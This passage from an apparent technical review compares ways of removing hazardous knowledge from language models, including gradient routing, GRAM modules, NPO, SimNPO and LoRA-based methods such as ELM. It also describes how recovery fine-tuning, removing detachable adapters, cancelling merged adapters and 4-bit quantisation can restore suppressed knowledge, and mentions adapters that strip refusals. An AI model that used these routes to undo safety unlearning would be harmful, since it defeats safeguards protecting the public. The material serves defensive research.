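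The difference was large in practice. When Shilov and colleagues applied the activation version to a model trained on Wikipedia, it finished with about the same losses as a model trained on lightly filtered data had a fifth of the way through training. In their own method, leaving the outgoing weights unmasked lowered the retain loss but worsened the trade-off between retaining and forgetting.

### Measuring what leaks

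Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove their knowledge of Spanish, a setup that let them control exactly how many labels were missing. The largest model had 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units for Spanish.

Filtering failed quickly as the share of unlabelled Spanish grew, while routing degraded slowly. With 1% unlabelled, the routed model's loss on Spanish almost matched a perfectly filtered model's. Its loss on English was about the same as a filtered model's 80% of the way through training. Across a wide range of classifier error rates, routing suppressed Spanish better than filtering whenever the classifier missed some of it. The advantage was clearest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

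They then asked how much the model had learned from the unlabelled Spanish outside the reserved part. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and looked up how much Spanish gave the same loss as the routed model after ablation. They define leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens needed in ordinary training / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed run

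With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model had trained on 144 million such tokens, and an ordinary model reached the same loss with 965,000:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

The remaining network learned less than 1% of what it would normally learn from the unlabelled Spanish. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because text it misses has its full effect. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

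Several features of the test make these numbers look too favourable. Spanish and English share few words, so they are easier to separate than virology and the rest of biology. Even with 20% unlabelled, more than 570 million labelled tokens had trained the reserved part, far more than a developer could expect to have for a rare hazard. Ablation can also make a model give Spanish words extremely low probabilities even though it retains some ability in the language. In their other tests, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by training a small adjustment for each token after ablation, but they left it out of the leakage calculation to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. The true leakage may therefore be higher.

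Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If that continues, routing will tolerate poor labels better at larger scales, but an eightfold range of very small models is a weak basis for extrapolation. Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with data poisoning, where a roughly constant number of bad documents can influence models of very different sizes. That suggests filters may have to become more accurate as models grow.

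Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by switching off all masks in a trained model and measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each part, relative to the size of its weights. Spanish produced much larger updates in the reserved part than English did, as expected if absorption occurs. In the rest of the network, however, English produced only slightly larger updates than Spanish, so the size of the updates cannot explain why so little Spanish leaks there. They suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

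Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, distinguish two effects that could each cause low leakage. The reserved part may already predict the unlabelled text well, which makes every update smaller. It may also take a larger share of each update, and they use "absorption" only for this second effect. Both occur in the two-unit network, where the error shrinks tenfold and the gradient for *b*₁ becomes nearly three times that for *a*₁. In exploratory experiments on small models, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation that Shilov and colleagues report, and they call their own evidence for absorption weak. They trained their models with reinforcement learning rather than on text, so the two findings need not conflict. Routing works in these tests despite missing labels, but nobody has established why.

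### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues also trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels were naturally noisy because an article filed under medicine or chemistry may contain plenty of biology. They compared routing against a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table converts the final losses to compute ratios, where 1 matches an ordinary model. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps it took to bring the loss on biology back to an ordinary model's level.

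| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Recovery steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 350 |
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 325 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 350 |
| RMU | | | | 50 |

Routing suppressed biology slightly more than the strict filter and kept much more knowledge of related subjects. It did worse than both filters on general knowledge, where the filtered models score above 1 because they used the freed training time to train on other articles. Shilov and colleagues put routing's general-knowledge penalty at 5% of the training compute in one place and 6% in another. The pattern was the same when they repeated the experiment with military history as the target.

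Part of the suppression occurred because the model never learned biology well. Its compute ratio on the subject was only 0.15 even before ablation, because the reserved part was small and the mask kept the rest of the network from contributing. A looser version, with a larger reserved part and fewer masked weights, had a ratio of 0.70 before ablation and 0.12 after it. The strict version is acceptable for a developer who wants only the suppressed model, but a developer who also wants a capable full model has to give up some suppression.

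In the recovery test, half of the fine-tuning text was biology, at 260,000 tokens a step. The routed model therefore needed about 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million for RMU. The whole corpus contained only about 137 million. These totals are far larger than the 0.1 to 0.2 million tokens of medical text that Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed, but a single step here used more than that, so the ratio between methods within the experiment means more than the totals.

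A damaged model might also relearn slowly just because it is worse at everything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also attacked filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss was about the same as the routed model's. The routed model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which they took as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed less thoroughly than the rest.

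### One module for each subject

A developer may need to suppress several subjects and may want different combinations for different uses. Roland and colleagues extended routing to this case in July 2026 with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Every layer has a large core MLP and a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of those that are switched on:

output = core(*h*) + Σ *m*ᵢ · moduleᵢ(*h*)

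Here *h* is the layer's input and *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The label on the text determines which module trains, and after training the developer chooses which modules to keep. Three settings control the training.

- On text about a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module make the prediction together. The module always updates, while the core updates only with a probability called the auxiliary spread.

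- On general text, the core updates every time. With a probability called core robustness, a randomly chosen module is also on and updates too, so that the core gets used to working with and without modules.

- The auxiliary factor sets how often text on each sensitive subject comes up in training. Raising it gives a small module more practice.

The auxiliary spread lets labelled forget text change the part of the network that stays, which Selective Gradient Masking prevents. In experiments on synthetic children's stories, raising the spread from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics. But it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. Recovery fine-tuning then brought that ratio to 0.97, so deleting a module at a spread of 1 had almost no lasting effect.

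Core robustness works best at moderate values. When it was set to 0, the core had a ratio of 0.98 by itself but only 0.87 with a module on. When it was set to 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 without them. Roland and colleagues recommend a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 and a core robustness of 0.2 to 0.5.

Modules can be switched on or off at run time without retraining, so a company could give approved users more modules than the public. A module can also be partly on. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, performance on its subject rose steadily while performance on general text stayed flat.

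### Comparison with filtered models and LoRA branches

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a specialised or private body of code. The models trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each subject. The general text included arXiv papers, converted the same way as the sensitive papers, so that a model could not improve on virology papers just by learning how papers are formatted.

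Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with models trained separately on filtered data, each on the general text plus at most one of the four subjects. They also tried LoRA branches, an alternative that takes less compute. They trained one model on the general text, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA addition for each subject on a mixture of that subject and general text. Leaving out an addition gives a model without that subject. Because the frozen model never trained on the labelled text, this method doesn't have to suppress knowledge already in the frozen weights, as LoRA unlearning does.

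GRAM and the LoRA branches both came close to the filtered models on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. With its module on, GRAM reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology, against 0.95 for the LoRA branch. Both resisted recovery fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models did. This fine-tuning used 512 sequences of text on the removed subject, 1.3% of what the full model had trained on, for up to 200 passes. It largely restored the subjects in models treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the text it is meant to forget.

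The same comparison on children's stories gives a sense of the size of these effects:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA branches gave the lowest ratios on removed topics here, but they also did worst on general stories, so some of their apparent advantage comes from the model being weaker overall.

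The results at 100 million parameters hardly changed when Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA additions, or the branches as small MLPs. The results depended instead on whether the modules trained alongside the core or afterwards.

GRAM outperformed LoRA when several modules were active at once. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four active, although it had never trained in that configuration. The LoRA adapters interfered with one another, and performance fell on every subject. Roland and colleagues cannot yet explain the difference. They note that the experiment suited LoRA, because each subject had little text and training on it was brief.

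### Missing labels and larger models

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. Filtering and the LoRA branches had to treat all unlabelled text as general, while GRAM switched on every module for this text and let all the weights update. In 400-million-parameter models, the average compute ratio on the four removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for each of the other methods. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. To get this result, they had to shrink each module to about an eighth of its usual size relative to the core.

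A ratio of 0.60 is still high. Missing labels are probably not the main reason, because a GRAM model with 200 million parameters and complete labels had a ratio of 0.69. The general web text and scientific papers already contain much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper. The ratio of 0.01 on Wikipedia biology comes from a different corpus and a stricter mask, so comparing it with 0.60 does not show which method is better.

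The missing half of the labels was also chosen at random. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes. They may catch journal articles but miss forum posts, or catch English text but miss French. Absorption would then have to carry over from the kind of text the classifier recognises to the kind it misses. Ward and colleagues tested systematic blind spots, but they targeted unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

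Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion. Filtering, GRAM and LoRA branches all suppressed the removed subjects more as the models grew, while general performance stayed close to that of ordinary models. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works, which general text also teaches. In larger models, more of the improvement comes from knowledge of the subject, which a filtered model cannot learn from the remaining text.

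Resistance to recovery fine-tuning also seemed to grow with model size, but the attack used about 0.5 million tokens per subject at every size. For the smallest model, that was over 20% of the text on each subject in the full corpus, and for the largest it was about 0.2%. The trend might not have appeared if the amount of attack data had grown with the model.

The result at 5 billion parameters also needs care because the training program had changed. Large training runs add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In GRAM's smaller models, gradients from general text got mixed into the modules' updates and diluted them, and the team compensated by raising the auxiliary factor. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the mixing but kept the higher factor, so the model did better on the retained subject than the trend predicted. In a single run at 200 million parameters,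 the fix alone raised the ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects at about 0.7. The 2- and 5-billion-parameter results also come from one run each.

### The fivefold saving

With four sensitive subjects, Roland and colleagues considered five capability profiles, one with general knowledge only and four that each add one subject. At six operations per parameter per token, one 800-million-parameter run costs about

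6 × 0.8 × 10⁹ × 16.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 0.8 × 10²⁰ operations

Filtering needs five training runs, one for each profile, which take about 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations in total. GRAM needs one run and a fifth of the computation, because Roland and colleagues shortened its training to offset the computation its modules add. Storage falls by nearly as much. The five filtered models have 4 billion parameters in total, while a GRAM model has about 1 billion, including four modules of 49 million each.

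Keeping or removing each of the four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 profiles from the same training run, while filtering would need 16 runs. A developer who wants only one suppressed model needs a single run with either method. LoRA branches reduce training as much as GRAM does on the five profiles, so the reasons to prefer GRAM depend on how the two methods handle missing labels and combinations of subjects.

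### Deciding before training

Routing requires more planning than methods applied after training. Before pretraining, the developer has to choose the subjects, label enough text for each, reserve the units or build the modules, and set the masks or probabilities. Cloud and colleagues found their results sensitive to these choices, and the strict Wikipedia model's poor performance on biology shows how much damage one setting can do. If developers discover a new hazard after training, the model will have no module for it. Roland and colleagues add that a production version would take substantial engineering work, which large developers may prefer to avoid.

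Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to finished models. They attached two sets of new units, froze the original weights, and routed flagged training examples into the set that they later deleted. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and a 32-billion-parameter model in ordinary fine-tuning, the largest in any gradient-routing experiment so far. Cloud and colleagues had tried reinforcement learning only with a tiny agent in a grid of squares. But deleting the new units can remove only what the model learned while it had them, so virology learned in pretraining would remain in the frozen weights.

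The largest test of knowledge removal is on Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model, and nearly all the evidence on such removal consists of loss measurements. Shilov and colleagues wrote that their models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP. Nobody has yet repeated the ten-thousand-step attack on a routed model or tested one with hazardous questions in several formats. It is also unknown how well the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, which may change every weight again.

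## Unlearning through outputs and LoRA adapters

Most developers who want to suppress a capability start from a finished model. The most direct method is to train it further so that it gives a lower probability to forget text. Methods of this kind usually minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain term falls as it gets better on the retain set. λ sets the balance between them. The developer also has to choose which parameters training can change. LoRA is one way to restrict them, and it works with any forget term.

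### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget term is ordinary training with the sign reversed:

L_GA = average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the forget set

Here *y* is the text to forget and *x* is the prompt or text that precedes it. Minimising this term makes *y* less likely, but the term has no minimum. It is −4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and −9.2 when *p* is 0.0001, and it keeps falling as *p* approaches zero.

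The updates do not fade either. A model turns a raw score *z* for each possible token into a probability, and the gradient for the right token's score is

∂ log *p* / ∂*z* = 1 − *p*

Ordinary training raises a token's logit *z* in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so the updates shrink as the model learns the token. Gradient ascent lowers *z* in proportion to the same quantity, so its updates grow as the model forgets. The gradient on *z* has a magnitude of 0.01 when *p* = 0.99 and nearly 1 when *p* is close to 0. These updates change weights that the model also uses for other subjects.

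In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They studied it on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Ideally, it would then match a second model fine-tuned without those authors. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models, so a value above 0.05 means that the test cannot clearly distinguish them. When the target was 1% of the authors, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically. Stopping early would help, but the best time to stop varied between runs with no clear pattern.

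### The retain term

The usual retain term is the ordinary loss on the retain set:

L_retain = −average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the retain set

Some developers instead penalise any change from the original model's probabilities on retain text. Gradient ascent with a retain term is called gradient difference. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with other methods for making a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget 5% of the TOFU authors. "Utility" combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and facts about the world.

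| Model | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned without the forgotten authors | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.001 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.001 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The retain term preserved most of the model's utility, but the resulting model still did not resemble one never trained on data about the authors. The forget term also still has no minimum when a retain term is added. In a small synthetic experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, gradient ascent eventually ruined performance on retained data even with a retain term.

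With a better forget term, the retain term can improve forgetting too. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used NPO as the forget term and raised the retain term's weight from 0 to 2, both utility and forget quality rose. Beyond 2, forget quality fell again. They suspect that retain text preserves the form of a good answer while the forget term removes the specific facts.

### Negative preference optimisation

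NPO replaces the runaway term with one that levels off. It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a fine-tuning method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. NPO keeps only the disfavoured answer, which is the forget text:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + *R*^β),  where *R* = *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*_original(*y* | *x*)

*R* compares the model's present probability for the whole text with the original model's, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As *R* approaches zero, so does the loss. Its gradient is the gradient of ascent multiplied by a weight:

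weight = 2*R*^β / (1 + *R*^β)

At the start of training, *R* is 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. Suppose β is 0.1 and every token of a 20-token answer has become ten times less likely. *R* is then 10⁻²⁰, *R*^β is 0.01 and the weight is about 0.02. Training now does little to make that answer even less likely, but it continues to suppress answers the model still predicts well. A smaller β delays this slowdown, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

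Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that reached a forget quality above 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility when the task was to forget 10% of the authors. With a heavier retain term, it could forget up to 90% of them.

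### SimNPO

*Simplicity Prevails* identifies a weakness in measuring progress against the original model. NPO tries to make every forget text much less likely than it was, including texts the model barely knew. It also starts with the same weight of 1 for every text, so it can do much of gradient ascent's damage before the braking begins. SimNPO drops the original model and divides by length instead:

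L_SimNPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + *p*(*y* | *x*)^(β/*n*))

Here *n* is the number of tokens in *y*. (The full version has an extra margin parameter, which its developers usually set to zero.) The weight on the ascent gradient becomes

weight = (1/*n*) · 2*p*^(β/*n*) / (1 + *p*^(β/*n*))

The strength of the unlearning update on a text now depends on the text's likelihood per token, regardless of the probability the original model assigned to it. The factor 1/*n*, where *n* is the text's length in tokens, weakens the update on long texts, which *Simplicity Prevails* found easier to forget. NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the TOFU answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

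SimNPO did better than NPO on a second benchmark, MUSE, which tests whether a model can forget particular news articles or the Harry Potter books. On the books, it scored 48 on related material the model was supposed to retain, against 24 for NPO and 67 for the original model. On the news articles, however, it still scored 45 on knowledge the model was supposed to forget. The original model scored 63 and a model trained without the articles scored 33, so SimNPO removed only about 60% of the difference.

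### The same objectives on hazardous knowledge

Forgetting a set of invented authors is a narrower task than forgetting a field of biology. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods, including NPO and RMU on WMDP, and repeated the WMDP tests of those two on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The second-to-last row of the table shows WMDP accuracy after further training on forget text, and the last row shows it after separate training on each of three unrelated tasks.

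| Measure | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy | 36% | 32% |
| MMLU accuracy | 72% | 76% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 14% | 45% |
| WMDP after training on forget text | 69% | 79% |
| WMDP after training on unrelated tasks | 53% to 70% | 32% to 36% |

The team experimented on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and limited recovery training to 100 steps of four examples each. As in the earlier free-form tests, NPO did far more damage than RMU, and the NPO model could no longer solve any arithmetic problems. It also recovered much of its WMDP score after training on arithmetic, sentiment and logical inference, none of which teaches biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. When the training used the forget text itself, NPO resisted recovery slightly better than RMU, though neither resisted it well.

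SimNPO suppressed free-form answers on the Llama model even more thoroughly than NPO did, leaving none that implied the correct answer. But when Fan and colleagues varied SimNPO's settings, stronger suppression reduced general ability more than RMU did.

Making the right text less likely also does not necessarily reduce skill by the same amount. Proud and Fram used NPO to unlearn Perl programming in Qwen3-8B. After the tokens of correct programs became about 22% less likely on average, the model still solved 85% to 92% as many test problems as before.

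NPO and SimNPO penalise an answer without specifying what should replace it, which may explain some of the broken text. A developer can supply a replacement, such as "I don't know", and train the model to prefer it. Fan and colleagues found that a DPO version of this method kept arithmetic and instruction-following close to the original Llama model's level. But 24% of the trained model's free-form answers still implied the correct answer, and a model that has learned to say "I don't know" may be refusing to answer rather than lacking the knowledge.

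### What LoRA changes

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a weight matrix *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices beside it:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) · *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the rank, and α scales the addition. Training usually starts with *B* at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, the sizes are

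- full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- LoRA: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78%

*A* reduces the layer's input to 16 numbers, and *B* turns them into a correction to its output. The adapter leaves the output unchanged for any input that *A* maps to zero, and these inputs form a 4,080-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional input space. *BLADE*, an unlearning method from August 2026, relies on this restriction to keep aggressive forgetting from changing the weights too much. However, the rank limits only the directions of the change, not its size, because the entries of *B* and *A* can grow without bound. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, 2025) reports that gradient difference remains severely unstable with LoRA.

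LoRA only specifies the form of a weight update and can be trained with any objective, from gradient ascent to circuit breaking. A result for "LoRA unlearning" therefore also depends on the objective, the rank and the choice of layers.

### Detachable and merged adapters

A developer can distribute a LoRA addition, called an adapter, as a separate file. The software then computes *Wx* + (α/*r*)*B*(*Ax*) for each input *x*, and anyone who leaves out the adapter gets the original model back. *BLADE* (2026) lists this as a convenience, because the developer can easily undo a change or handle a new request. In an open-weight release, it makes the unlearning ineffective, because users can remove the adapter too. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that deactivating such added parts brings back the unlearned content. A company that hosts the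 model can still use a detachable adapter, since its customers cannot switch it off.

Alternatively, the developer can add (α/*r*)*BA* to *W* and release only the sum, so users have no adapter to remove. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) train an adapter to keep forgotten facts from returning under later fine-tuning, merge it into the weights this way, and discard everything else before release.

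Merging the adapter offers no protection if the original weights are already public, because an attacker can download those instead. Even if they are private, another rank-16 adapter could exactly cancel a merged rank-16 change, so a low-compute LoRA attack has enough capacity to reverse the edit. The attacker would still have to find that adapter by training, and we can't tell from the rank alone how long this would take.

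### Erasure of Language Memory

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), the best-documented LoRA method for removing hazardous knowledge. ELM trains the model to imitate a complete set of probabilities on forget text, and it derives those probabilities from the model itself.

The method runs the original model on a hazardous passage three times: once as it stands, once after a prefix that attributes the text to an expert in bioweapons, and once after a prefix that attributes it to a novice. For each possible next token, the target is

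*p*_target ∝ *p* · (*p*_novice / *p*_expert)^η

where η sets the strength. Suppose only two tokens are possible, a precise term and a vague one, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. The expert prefix makes the precise term 0.8 likely and the novice prefix makes it 0.2 likely. With η = 1, the precise term gets 0.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.125 and the vague one 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.06 and 0.94.

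Training then fits LoRA adapters in the model's early layers to this target. A second loss term keeps the original probabilities on retain text, and a third, used only for smaller models, preserves fluent writing. Because the target is fixed, the forget loss has a minimum where training can settle. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 short passages for biology and 1,000 for cybersecurity.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
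|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, original | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ELM | 32.7% | 27.5% | 78.8% |

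ELM reduced every model's accuracy on the erased subjects to near the 25% expected from random guessing and lowered MMLU scores by about two points. ELM and RMU performed about equally well on Zephyr, but RMU did poorly on Llama. A second language model rated ELM's text on the erased subjects as much more natural than RMU's on Zephyr, but less natural on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Later tests were less favourable. Fan and colleagues applied ELM to the same Llama model and asked for free-form answers, and 38% of the answers implied the correct one, more than twice the rate after RMU. The researchers also found that ELM offered almost no resistance to prompts optimised to draw out the knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues had reported strong resistance to such attacks, but Fan and colleagues used an enhanced version, which may explain the disagreement.

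### Turning a temporary block into an adapter

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) presents the Knowledge Immunization Framework, a three-stage method that uses LoRA to make a temporary block permanent.

1. They ask the model many questions about a real person or thing and record its MLP activations. The average difference between these and random noise gives a direction *d*, which they treat as the subject's signature.

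2. They insert a small module that replaces an activation *h* with *h* + *a*(*h* · *d*)*d*. With *a* = −1 and *d* of length 1, this deletes the part of *h* that lies along *d* and leaves the rest alone.

3. When the module intervenes, they save the resulting refusal together with the answer the unblocked model would have given. They train a LoRA adapter to prefer the refusal and to give the subject's name a low probability, after which they can remove the module.

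The framework reached a forget quality of about 0.99 and a utility of 0.62 on the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, matching a model never trained on that 10%. Mahmood and colleagues also tested it on nine models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using facts about real subjects. They class four of the results as "true erasure", three as concealment and two as unstable. They conclude that standard models achieve erasure at every scale, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model is in the concealment group in their table.

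Even the four successes need a stricter test, such as recovery fine-tuning. They count as "true erasure" because the model rarely produces the subject's name and gives it little probability in the first steps of an answer, but the adapter's training directly lowers those same probabilities. The signature may also be less specific than its name suggests, because comparing a person with random noise can pick up any difference between ordinary questions and noise.

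### Low-rank against full-parameter training

Studies disagree on whether LoRA adapters unlearn better or worse than full fine-tuning. Gandikota and colleagues found that adapters in early layers removed knowledge with less harm to unrelated abilities than general fine-tuning. *LUNE* (2025), which trains adapters on negative examples, also reports that they beat full fine-tuning on forgetting, resistance to adversarial prompts and general utility. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, write that standard LoRA often unlearns poorly because it can change the model too little. They cite Cha and colleagues, whose method LoKU addresses this by choosing the adapters' starting values with Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on each weight.

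These findings could all be right for different objectives and settings. A low-rank update protects a model from a destructive forget term, but it may also prevent a gentler term from removing enough knowledge. The few direct comparisons on hazardous knowledge do not settle which approach better resists relearning. A fair test would train one objective at several ranks and at full rank, stop each model at the same level of damage, and then apply the same recovery fine-tuning to each.

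Li, Tao and colleagues provide some evidence that a merged adapter can slow relearning. Adding their adapter to models that had already undergone unlearning by other methods reduced the recovery of forgotten facts by about 30 percentage points on average. The facts came from two question-answering benchmarks, one of them TOFU, so the result may not hold for a whole field of knowledge.

### How rounding erases a small edit

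Developers usually keep weights in 32-bit precision during training but often release them in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number. Between 0.0078 and 0.0156, it is 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.000061. A change of less than half the gap rounds back to the starting value.

Proud and Fram work through a weight near 0.0123, whose closest bf16 value is 0.012329:

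- A change of 0.00001 is about 0.16 of a gap. The weight rounds back to 0.012329, and the edit vanishes.
- A change of 0.0001 is about 1.64 gaps. The weight rounds to 0.012451, two gaps higher, and the edit survives.

Ten training steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ could produce the smaller change, and ten steps at 10⁻⁵ could produce the larger one. In general, bf16 rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight. This rounding is especially likely to affect unlearning because developers keep their edits small to protect the model's other abilities.

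Proud and Fram suppressed Perl with gradient ascent or SimNPO, which lowered the probability of correct programs. The drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved bf16 copies than in the 32-bit models. The saved copies were also run with lower-precision arithmetic, so storage alone may not explain the difference. A follow-up with four methods was inconclusive.

Rounding can also undo most of the effect of an attack that uses a low learning rate. In one test, Proud and Fram retrained a Perl-suppressed model on eight examples at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the 16-bit version lost 82% of the recovered performance. At 10⁻⁵ and above, nearly all of the recovery survived wherever they could measure it. An attacker can use a higher rate, so bf16 is no defence, but a tester who tries only low rates may mistake the effect of rounding for resistance to retraining.

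The number of weight changes erased when an adapter is merged does not predict the effect on behaviour. Proud and Fram merged eight LoRA adapters into a 1.5-billion-parameter model in bf16, which erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes to individual weights. Out of 200 harmful requests, the number the model complied with changed by between −8 and +4. Rounding erased the changes that were small relative to their weights, so the remaining changes may have produced most of the effect. These adapters removed refusals rather than knowledge, and merging might affect an unlearning adapter differently. Keeping the adapter separate avoids the problem because its small values are not added to much larger ones before rounding.

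### Four-bit models

Many people who run open-weight models compress them further, a step called quantisation. A simple version divides the weights into blocks and rounds each weight to a multiple of a step Δ:

Δ = largest absolute weight in the block / 2^(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.08, the step is 0.000625 at 8 bits and 0.01 at 4 bits. In the 4-bit version, every weight between 0.005 and 0.015 becomes 0.01. A weight of 0.0123 would have to rise by 0.0027 to change its stored value, 27 times as much as the edit that survived in bf16.

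Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits can restore most of the knowledge it was meant to forget. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, with and without retain terms, to the news and Harry Potter tasks of MUSE. Models trained with a retain term kept an average of 21% of that knowledge before rounding and 83% after it. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, and two more sophisticated 4-bit methods gave nearly the same result as simple rounding.

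The effect is clearest on the books. After NPO with a retain term, the model scored 0.4 out of 100 for reproducing their wording. When the model was compressed to 4 bits, its score rose to 66, compared with 85 for the original model in 4 bits and 14 for one that had never trained on the books. This is probably because unlearning had changed most weights by less than a rounding step, so the compressed versions of the original and unlearned models were almost the same. The model unlearned by gradient ascent without a retain term still scored zero after compression, but only because the unlearning had destroyed it.

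Larger weight changes should survive compression. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained only the parts of the network with the strongest gradients on forget text. With NPO, this kept the score for recalling the books' wording at zero in 4 bits. But with gradient difference, the same changes to training cut a score for truthful answers from 35 to 0.2. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) also concentrates large changes in a few matrices, and 4-bit rounding restored little or none of the unlearned material in the three models tested.

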